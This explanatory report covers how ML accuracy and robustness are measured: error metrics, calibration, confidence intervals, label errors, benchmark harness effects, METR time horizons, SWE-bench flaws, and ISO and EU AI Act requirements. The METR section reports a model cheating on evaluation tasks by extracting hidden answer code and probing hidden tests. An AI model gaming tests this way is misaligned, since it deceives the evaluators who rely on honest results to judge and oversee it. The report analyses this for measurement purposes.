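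Usman and colleagues found a more extreme case in their small collision-avoidance network. The network satisfied one property on all 228 test inputs to which it applied, but according to the count, it satisfied the property on only 73.56% of all possible inputs in the same region. If the test inputs had been a random sample of that region, the chance of 228 successes would have been about 1 in 10³⁰, so they came from a different distribution.

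The count may be no closer to the truth, because it treats all possible combinations of input values as equally likely. The total is around 10⁹⁴ for only five inputs, presumably because it includes every number that the computer can represent. If these are floating-point numbers, they lie far closer together near zero, so small values would make up a much larger share of the count than of an aircraft's sensor readings. A pilot would need the failure rate in real encounters, which neither figure provides.

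One reply is to estimate the distribution from how the system is used. An operational profile lists the conditions a system meets in service and how often each occurs. John Musa of AT&T popularised such profiles for ordinary software in the early 1990s. With a profile, an evaluator can test each condition separately and combine the results, as in the day and night example. Zhao and colleagues (2021) proposed a finer version for classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*. They divide the inputs into small cells, multiply each cell's probability in use by the error rate in it, and add up the products.

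A profile is an estimate, and its gaps limit what an evaluator can claim. Suppose a manufacturer records 10,000 separate hours of driving and never meets freezing fog. By the same 3/n rule, freezing fog could make up as much as 0.03% of driving hours. If the detector misses every pedestrian in freezing fog, and pedestrians step out as often then as at other times, its overall miss rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000 even if it misses none in other conditions. To show a miss rate of 10⁻⁵, the manufacturer would need either a much longer record or separate tests in freezing fog.

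Evaluators can also report a limit on the failure rate that holds for every distribution in a set. If the share of encounters at night could be anything from 0% to 40%, the detector's miss rate is at most 0.41%. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* takes this approach for inputs whose probabilities, and the dependence between them, are only partly known.

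The result depends heavily on how the evaluator defines the set of distributions. If up to 1% of the total probability can shift to other inputs, all of it could shift to inputs on which the model fails, so a measured rate of 10⁻⁶ would become a limit of just over 1%. If the evaluator instead assumes that no input is more than ten times as common in service as in the test, the limit is 10⁻⁵. This is still useful, but the assumption excludes any condition that the test left out. If the set contains every possible distribution, the limit is 100% when any failing input exists, because some distribution always produces that input, and 0% otherwise. This limit gives the same information as the Boolean verdict.

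After release, the manufacturer can compare the assumed distribution with the real one. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10 hours a day and encounter pedestrians stepping out at a rate of 0.1 per hour, which gives 1,000 encounters a day. The manufacturer has claimed a miss rate of 10⁻⁵, but the true rate is 10⁻⁴. Over 30 days, or 30,000 encounters, the fleet's cameras will miss three pedestrians on average. If the claimed rate were correct, the chance of three or more misses would be only about 0.4%, so three misses would give the manufacturer good reason to investigate.

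This works only if someone notices the misses. A camera that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't record an error, so the manufacturer needs another source, such as the second sensor, reports from passengers or people who review a sample of the recordings. Monitoring the conditions is easier, because a car can log darkness, rain and location without anyone checking whether its detector was right. If 40% of encounters happen at night instead of the expected 5%, the manufacturer can recalculate the miss rate before anyone is hurt. But these logs show only changes in conditions that the engineers thought to record.

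## Measuring accuracy and task performance

A miss rate covers only one kind of mistake. A pedestrian detector can also make the car stop on an empty road. Developers who want a single number for both kinds of mistake usually report accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. Accuracy works well when the answers are about equally common and the mistakes about equally serious, but neither condition holds for pedestrian detection.

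Suppose a test set contains 10,000 camera frames, of which 100 show one pedestrian each. A detector that never reports anyone is right about 9,900 frames, so its accuracy is 99%. A second detector finds 95 of the pedestrians and raises false alarms in 200 of the empty frames. It makes 205 mistakes, so its accuracy is 97.95%, and an engineer who chose by accuracy would install the first detector.

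### Precision, recall and the cost of a mistake

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector reports, here 95 ÷ 100 = 95%. Precision is the share of its reports that are right, here 95 ÷ 295 = 32%. Several other measures combine the same four counts: pedestrians found, pedestrians missed, false alarms and frames correctly left unflagged.

| Measure | Never reports anyone | Finds 95, with 200 false alarms | Suits cases where |
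|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 97.95% | Both mistakes cost the same |
| Recall | 0% | 95% | A miss is far worse than a false alarm |
| Precision | Undefined | 32% | Acting on a false report is expensive |
| False-alarm rate (false alarms ÷ empty frames) | 0% | 2.0% | The number of alarms over time matters |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of recall and the share of empty frames left alone) | 50% | 96.5% | Both groups matter equally, however rare one is |
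| F1 (2 × found ÷ (2 × found + missed + false alarms)) | 0% | 48% | Misses and false alarms cost the same, and empty frames don't matter |

An engineer who can assign a weight to each kind of mistake doesn't need to choose from this list. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the silent detector's weighted errors total 100k and the other detector's total 5k + 200. The second detector is better once k exceeds about 2.1. Using accuracy is equivalent to setting k to 1, which is unreasonable for pedestrian detection.

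*An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) gives a logic for writing such requirements, with pedestrian detection as the running example. Its operator for conditional probability can express both main measures. Recall is the probability that the detector reports a pedestrian when one is present, and precision is the probability that a pedestrian is present when the detector reports one. In this logic, a requirement such as "fails at most 5% of the time" is true or false only for a particular dataset, so a detector can satisfy it on one test set and violate it on another.

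Precision changes most between datasets because it depends on how common pedestrians are. On a country road where only 10 frames in 10,000 show a pedestrian, the same detector, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would find 9 or 10 pedestrians and raise about 202 false alarms, giving a precision under 5%. On a shopping street where half the frames show a pedestrian, its precision would be 98%.

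All these figures also depend on a threshold. Most detectors give each frame a score and report a pedestrian if it exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and adds false alarms, so a recall figure should be reported with the precision or false-alarm rate measured at the same threshold.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve. The area equals the chance that a random frame with a pedestrian gets a higher score than a random frame without one. But it also includes thresholds at which the car would brake for a third of the frames without a pedestrian. A manufacturer learns more from the recall at the highest false-alarm rate it can accept.

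Evaluating detectors that draw a box around each pedestrian also requires a rule for how well the box must fit. The usual measure divides the area the drawn and true boxes share by the total area they cover. If a box of 100 by 200 pixels is 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low, the result is 14,400 ÷ 25,600, or 0.56. An evaluator who requires at least 0.5 counts the pedestrian as found, while one who requires 0.7 counts a miss and a false alarm.

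### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% should be correct. Calibration matters when other systems or people rely on those probabilities, such as a program that combines camera and radar data, or a hospital that sends uncertain scans to a radiologist.

The common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 95% average confidence and 90% accuracy, and 400 with 70% average confidence and 75% accuracy. Both gaps are 5 points, so the error is 5 points. If all 1,000 answers were in one bin, the average confidence would be 85% and the accuracy 84%,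 so the error would be 1 point.

A well-calibrated model can still be useless. A detector that gives every frame a 1% chance of containing a pedestrian is perfectly calibrated on the test set of 10,000 frames, but it can't distinguish frames with pedestrians from frames without them. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), penalises this failure as well as poor calibration. The detector still scores 0.0099, close to the ideal score of 0, because only 1% of the frames contain a pedestrian. A model's Brier score therefore needs to be reported with this baseline.

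Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the large image classifiers of the time were overconfident. Dividing a network's scores by one constant, fitted on separate data, corrected most of the overconfidence without changing any predicted label. How well the correction works in service depends on how closely the fitting data matches the data in service. Mohseni and colleagues warn that the prediction probabilities of deep networks do not fully represent uncertainty, so a monitor that relies on them is not guaranteed to catch failures.

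### How much uncertainty a score carries

A score from a finite test set is an estimate. For a share p measured on n independent items, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A model that answers 95% of 1,000 items correctly therefore has an interval of about ±1.4 percentage points. The relevant n depends on the measure. In the pedestrian example, n is 10,000 frames for accuracy, which gives an interval of ±0.3 points, but only 100 pedestrians for recall, which gives an exact interval of 89% to 98%.

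Related questions provide less information than independent ones. Many reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of them wrong. Suppose a test has 100 passages with ten questions each, and the correlation between results on the same passage is 0.3. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the interval widens from ±1.4 to ±2.6 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, sets out the corrections for language models and reports that on some popular tests the corrected standard error was more than three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

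Comparing two models on the same items can narrow the confidence interval for the difference between their scores. If model A scores 95% and model B scores 96% on separate sets of 1,000 items, the 1-point difference has an interval of about ±1.8 points and could be due to chance. If they instead answer the same 1,000 items, and B alone is right on 15 and A alone on 5, their results differ on only those 20 items. The interval shrinks to about ±0.9 points, and B is probably better. Readers can't calculate this narrower interval if the evaluator publishes only the two totals.

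Language models may also answer the same question differently each time. Repeating every question reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty that comes from having only 1,000 questions. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, asking each one ten times narrows the interval from ±1.4 to ±0.4 percentage points, but if it always gets the same 950 right and the other 50 wrong, the interval stays at ±1.4 points.

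In that last case, two evaluators could still disagree about whether there is any uncertainty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), separates benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on all the questions that might have been in it. The model's benchmark accuracy is 95% with no uncertainty, because it would get the same 950 right every time. Its generalised accuracy is 95% ± 1.4 percentage points. A buyer whose questions will differ from those in the test needs the interval for generalised accuracy.

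Intervals of this kind do not account for the bias introduced by choosing the highest of several scores. If a developer tests six equally good settings, each with a standard error of 1 point, and reports the highest score, that score will exceed the true one by about 1.3 points on average.

### Wrong labels and new test sets

The formulas give the right values only if the labels are correct. If the annotators of the 10,000 frames overlooked 20 pedestrians and the detector found 19 of them, the evaluator would have counted those 19 reports as false alarms. Correcting the labels on these 0.2% of frames would raise precision from 32% to 39%, but accuracy only from 97.95% to 98.13%.

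Label errors also limit the score a good model can get. If 2% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, a model that is right 99% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, will score about 97% and fail a test with a 98% pass mark.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. The figure was about 6% for ImageNet's validation set, on which researchers usually report accuracy. On the mislabeled images, larger networks tended to score higher than smaller ones against the original labels but lower against the corrected labels, presumably because they had also learned the annotators' habits.

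Tests for language models have the same problem. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts recheck questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of the questions contain an error, and in virology they found errors in 57% of those they checked. Reviewers also disagreed about the error rate of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from 2025. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence, while the exam's organisers estimated about 18% for that area after their own review. Both groups used experts, which suggests that answer keys for questions this difficult are themselves subject to measurement error.

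A model can also do well on a test set because researchers have spent years tuning their methods to it. To check for this, Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. Their ranking stayed almost the same, whereas tuning to the old images would have changed it, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images. Engstrom and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation in 2020. Images for the new set had been selected by how often people agreed with the label, but this was estimated from a few people per image, and noise in the estimates let in harder images. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

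In 2024, Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise for language models by writing about 1,000 new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models showed little or no drop. Mohseni and colleagues report a more basic limitation: a fixed ImageNet test set does not represent the variety of open-world scenes well enough to evaluate the best classifiers. A new test set collected in the same way has the same limitation.

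### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether the accuracy that robust networks usually lose on unaltered images is an unavoidable cost.

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that a classifier may have to give up some accuracy to become robust. They constructed a task in which the label y is +1 or −1. One input feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Each of the other, weaker features equals a small multiple of y plus a lot of noise. With 900 weak features, a multiple of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of the weak features has the same sign as y 99.87% of the time, so a classifier that uses this average is 99.87% accurate. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can shift the expected value of the average from 0.1y to −0.1y, which reduces accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier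 that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without this attack.

They also proved that this trade-off applies to every classifier on this task. If a classifier's accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The proof concerns an artificial task, and real images may differ. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images with different labels. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair was about 0.21 apart in the maximum norm. The standard ε of 8/255, about 0.03, is far below half that distance, so the perturbation sets of differently labelled images do not overlap. A classifier can therefore be both fully accurate and fully robust on these images. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for failing to find one. Their result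 covers only the images in the dataset, and such a classifier could still fail on new ones.

Progress on the RobustBench leaderboard shows that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't fixed. The best CIFAR-10 model there is about 7 points more accurate on unaltered images than a model from 2018, and far more accurate under attack, because its developers used a larger network and far more training images. It is still less accurate on unaltered images than the best undefended model. Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the leading model, estimated in 2024 that further scaling would level off at around 90% robust accuracy. People also reach only about 90% on the attacked images, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Part of the remaining gap to perfect robust accuracy at this ε therefore comes from requiring models to give the original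 label even for those pictures.

An engineer who sets accuracy and robustness targets separately can easily write a requirement that no existing model meets. On CIFAR-10, targets of 97% accuracy and 70% robust accuracy each look attainable because different models reach them, but no model on the leaderboard reaches both. How much accuracy the engineer should give up for robustness depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of inputs is under attack, the leading robust model classifies 93.68% × (1 − q) + 73.71% × q of all inputs correctly. The best undefended model classifies 99.50% × (1 − q) correctly, assuming every attack on it succeeds. The robust model therefore makes fewer mistakes only if q exceeds about 7%, so the undefended model is more accurate for a camera that is almost never attacked. A simple count of mistakes is the wrong criterion for a face-recognition gate, however,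 because the attacked inputs are the ones that matter there.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

With language models, the software around the model can affect a score more than sampling error or the answer key does. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results under two test harnesses. A harness is the software through which a model receives each game and returns its moves. Astra also has six settings for how much it reasons before it answers.

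| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Memory affected the score far more than reasoning effort did, since Astra scored higher with the Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

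OpenAI had argued for the second kind of harness before Astra appeared. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game afresh after every move because the official harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the changed settings because its own products do.

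ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models because it gives every model the same minimal interface. It also believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games through that interface. It now publishes both results, each labelled with its harness. Both positions are reasonable because people use the results for different purposes. A buyer who will run Astra with the Adapter's features learns little from the 62.7% score, while a researcher can't use the 99.9% score to compare Astra with a rival's model unless that model gets equivalent help.

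Comparing scores across the columns is misleading. OpenAI put the 99.9% in its launch announcement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many outlets, including TNW, compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

Results from other harnesses make the ranking of models even less clear. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, has an official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims to have reached 99.95% with the same model and its own harness. If that claim is correct, the official difference between Opus 5 and Astra is weak evidence of what either can do with good tools.

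Even the human comparison depends on the scoring method. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the published play logs that the average tester would score only 48%, because the score penalizes wasted moves.

TNW also reports *Fortune*'s finding that OpenAI changed five figures in the Astra announcement after publishing it. The model's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, harness and run. Two Stanford researchers saw a practice of rerunning tests until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought late changes were normal before a launch, but proposed that companies state what changed whenever they revise a figure.

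### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR, an evaluation organisation in Berkeley, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the agent should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

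chance of success on a task of t hours = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where h is the horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed details of the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon under three rules.

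| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A small example shows how much the rule for scoring cheating can change the result. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds legitimately in 45% of attempts and cheats to get the answer in another 30%. If cheating counts as failure, the curve through (1 hour, 90%) and (16 hours, 45%) falls to 50% at 13 hours, which is the agent's horizon. If cheating counts as success, the second point rises to 75%, and the much flatter curve does not fall to 50% until 256 hours, an extrapolation to sixteen times the length of the longest task.

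METR has few long tasks to constrain the curve. Its suite contained 228 tasks when METR (2026) introduced the current version in January, and only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit reaches 11,400 hours.

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which suits someone who wants the work done as specified. This can understate capability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task if cheating had been impossible. Counting cheating as success treats a copied answer as proof of skill. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the rest are typical, but a model may cheat most where it would otherwise fail. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the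 long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond comparable models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication because it drew on confidential information, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

The measurement was imprecise even without cheating. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval was so wide because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee notes that the apparent acceleration in METR's chart could therefore be a statistical artifact.

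METR has since added much longer tasks to its tests, and some that call for judgment. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which they also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the results.

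This supports Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can grade, and that time horizons based on them greatly overestimate the length of task that models can handle in real research. The horizon is still a valid measure of performance on the tasks in the suite, but an employer who wants to know how long an agent can work on an ill-defined project needs results from projects of that kind.

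### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a change. Hidden tests check whether the change fixes the fault. These tests take the place of labels and, like labels, can be wrong.

In 2024, OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and it kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Changing only the selection of problems raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, with the same agent software.

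In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve, out of the 500 in the benchmark. It found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. Over a third of the 138 had tests that accept only one implementation, such as one using a function name that the description never mentions. Nearly a fifth had tests for features that the description didn't ask for.

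OpenAI chose problems on which models did badly, and unfair tests are one reason models do badly, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500, so a model that solved every problem correctly but couldn't guess what the flawed tests required could score as low as 83.6%.

Removing the 82 problems would change scores by different amounts for different models. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 problems and score 80%. If one passed none of the flawed problems and the other passed 41, their scores would rise to 95.7% (400 ÷ 418) and 85.9% (359 ÷ 418). A model might pass a flawed test because it happened to use the expected function name, or because the published fix was in its training data. The audit also found signs that leading models had been exposed to some of the problems before. Flawed tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them,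 so nobody can tell from a score alone whether it is too high or too low.

OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured the coding ability of leading models. Rather than defend a corrected score, it stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

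## What standards and laws require

OpenAI could stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores when it lost confidence in the tests, but a manufacturer that has to satisfy a regulator or a customer can't simply drop a measure. Its assessor usually looks for an accepted one in a standard or a law. International committees, the European Union and the US government have published documents on measuring accuracy and robustness. Several name metrics or test methods and others only describe a process, but none of the main ones sets a pass mark for a learned model.

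### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are writing a three-part series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), gives an overview of methods and contains no requirements. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Every camera fails in thick enough fog, so an assessor has to replace "any circumstances" with a list of specific circumstances.

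The overview sorts methods by what they can show. Statistical methods show whether a measured value reaches a target, such as a maximum number of defective units. Formal methods show whether a property holds everywhere in the domain of use. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement, and another team may not be able to reproduce the results. ISO expects evaluators to combine these methods, because each covers only part of robustness.

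Part 1 also describes a workflow in which the team states its goals and metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the team returns to an earlier step and may change the metrics. Changing a faulty metric is reasonable, but a team could also keep changing metrics until the system passes. An assessor should therefore ask for the test plan from before the first test and every later version.

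Part 2 (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) helps engineers select and apply formal methods, such as branch-and-bound proofs. The engineers have to specify the property to prove, including the norm, ε and the share of images on which the proof must succeed.

Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO (2025) circulated it for comment as a draft international standard dated 8 December 2025, with a warning that the text may change and that nobody may cite it as an International Standard. It describes four robustness properties that partly match those in Part 2:

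- Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes in a specified way.
- Sensitivity concerns whether the output, or the model's confidence, stays within a set range when the input changes.
- Relevance concerns whether the parts of the input that influenced the output make sense to a human reviewer.
- Reachability concerns whether a system that acts repeatedly, such as a car, can get into a specified set of states, such as a collision.

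Like standard robustness, stability does not depend on the correct label, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in every version of an image is perfectly stable.

The draft is the most specific part of the series, because it explains how to turn each measurement into a decision.

| Method in the draft | What the evaluator measures | How the evaluator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The fall in a task metric between expected and unexpected conditions | Robust if the drop is below a threshold |
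| Targeted tests | The share of tests that fail, such as texts whose label changes after a typo | Robust if the share is below a threshold |
| Reliability engineering | The violation probability | Robust if the probability is below a critical value |
| Separability | An estimate of the smallest change that alters the answer, as in the CLEVER score | Only for comparing models |
| Curvature | How sharply the network's output surface bends | Only for comparing models |

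The draft of Part 3 requires a threshold for three of the five methods but doesn't specify the values. The organisation must choose each threshold before the assessment, taking into account the task, the domain and existing good practice, and must document its reasons.

### How much the draft leaves open

The result of the performance-drop method depends heavily on the metric and threshold the organisation chooses. The detector that found 95 of 100 pedestrians in 10,000 frames and raised 200 false alarms had an accuracy of 97.95%. If it found no pedestrians in rain and raised the same number of false alarms, its accuracy would fall by only 0.95 points, to 97%. With accuracy as the metric and 1 point as the threshold, the draft's rule would classify the detector as robust to rain, even though its recall would fall by 95 points. The draft requires a metric that suits the task, which gives an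 assessor grounds to reject accuracy here, but it leaves people to judge which metrics are suitable.

Even when the metric is recall, a detector with a small drop can still perform poorly. Suppose one detector's recall falls from 95% to 90% in rain and another's falls from 80% to 78%. Under the draft's rule, the second is more robust because its recall drops by 2 points rather than 5, although it misses 22% of pedestrians in rain and the first misses 10%. The manufacturer therefore also needs a minimum recall for each condition.

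The rule compares the measured drop with the threshold, so an evaluator who wants to allow for sampling error has to do so when setting the threshold. If the first detector's 90% recall comes from 100 pedestrians in rain, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 95%. Even if the 95% recall in dry weather were exact, the true drop could be between zero and 13 points. With a threshold of 6 points, the detector would still pass because its measured drop is 5.

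ISO prefers organisations to set the threshold at the start of a project, but allows them to wait until the design stage and choose it in light of a baseline performance evaluation. A developer that has already measured a 9-point drop in rain could then set the threshold at 10. The written justification is the only safeguard against this, and an assessor should check whether it is based on the hazard or on the baseline.

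The developer also chooses the domain, the range of inputs the system is intended to handle. The draft separates robustness to unusual conditions inside the domain from robustness to conditions outside it, and the organisation documents which kind it is assessing. A manufacturer that defines its domain as daylight driving could report robustness within the domain without testing any night-time images. ISO also counts a change in the proportions of different inputs as a robustness concern. Its example is a German speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used by a group that is 80% male. The same reasoning applies to a pedestrian detector tested with 5% of encounters at night but used in a city where 40% occur at night.

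The draft requires evaluators to test each perturbation separately where possible, and to test "meaningful combinations". Just six perturbations, such as rain, darkness, glare, dirt, tilt and sensor noise, make 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. The draft doesn't list which combinations matter, so two evaluators could test entirely different ones.

Some of the draft's measures are also weak evidence of robustness. For example, the draft treats low Shannon entropy across all predictions as a sign of greater robustness. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, so a detector that gives every frame a 99.9% probability of "no pedestrian" has very low entropy even though it misses every pedestrian.

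The draft is more useful on the later stages of a system's life. If engineers change the network's arithmetic to fit the car's chip, the draft recommends a statistical check of how the change affects robustness. Once the car is on the road, the organisation must regularly collect representative data and test the network against the same thresholds as before release. A network that continues to learn must be tested on both its old and new data.

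### ISO/IEC TS 4213 on classification

The main international document on accuracy is ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification for measuring classifier performance. It defines metrics such as accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the area under the ROC curve. It also covers statistical tests for comparing models and precautions for a fair comparison, such as keeping test data out of training. Two laboratories that follow its definitions will calculate recall the same way, but one can still report recall and the other accuracy, and the specification sets no pass mark for either.

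The 2022 edition of TS 4213 covers only classification. The committee has been preparing a revision that also covers regression, clustering and recommendation, and ISO's draft of Part 3 cites TS 4213 with this wider scope. An assessor should therefore check which edition a test report used. Neither scope mentions drawing boxes around objects, so a laboratory that tests a pedestrian detector must still decide how closely a box has to fit the pedestrian.

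### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, and Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, must design it to achieve an "appropriate" level of all three and to perform consistently throughout its life. The article gives no figure or formula for deciding what is appropriate.

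Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. Providers must therefore set a quantitative pass mark themselves, probably one stated as a probability.

Providers must also declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. This helps buyers, who often get no such figures now, but it doesn't make the figures comparable. One supplier of the detector described above could truthfully declare an accuracy of 97.95%, while another supplier of the same detector could truthfully declare a recall of 95% and a precision of 32%.

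Article 15 of the Act requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, evidently because the drafters knew that such methods were missing. The Commission must do this with organisations such as metrology institutes, which maintain standards of measurement. The duty has no deadline and does not require providers to use the results.

A provider that chooses too low a level of accuracy or robustness risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties for high-risk systems. But the authority imposing the fine would also have to argue what level was appropriate, because the law sets no figure.

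These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The substance of the high-risk duties is unchanged, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* emphasises.

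### Harmonised standards on accuracy and robustness

EU law usually gives a word like "appropriate" a technical meaning through a harmonised standard. The Commission requests the standard, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write it through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it complies with the part of the law the standard covers.

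No harmonised standard yet covers accuracy or robustness under Article 15 of the AI Act. The Act's first harmonised standard is EN 18286, and the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). It covers quality management, so it gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A provider that follows it still has no official guidance on how often its model may be wrong. Article 15 also covers cybersecurity, for which CEN has a draft standard, *prEN 18282*, that entered public enquiry in May 2026.

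The committee has recently split its work on accuracy and robustness, which previously shared Part 2 of the framework, into separate projects. The German standards body DIN, in its *AI trustworthiness framework* listing, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both accuracy (prEN 18229-4) and robustness (prEN 18229-5). DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but its abstract describes requirements for transparency.

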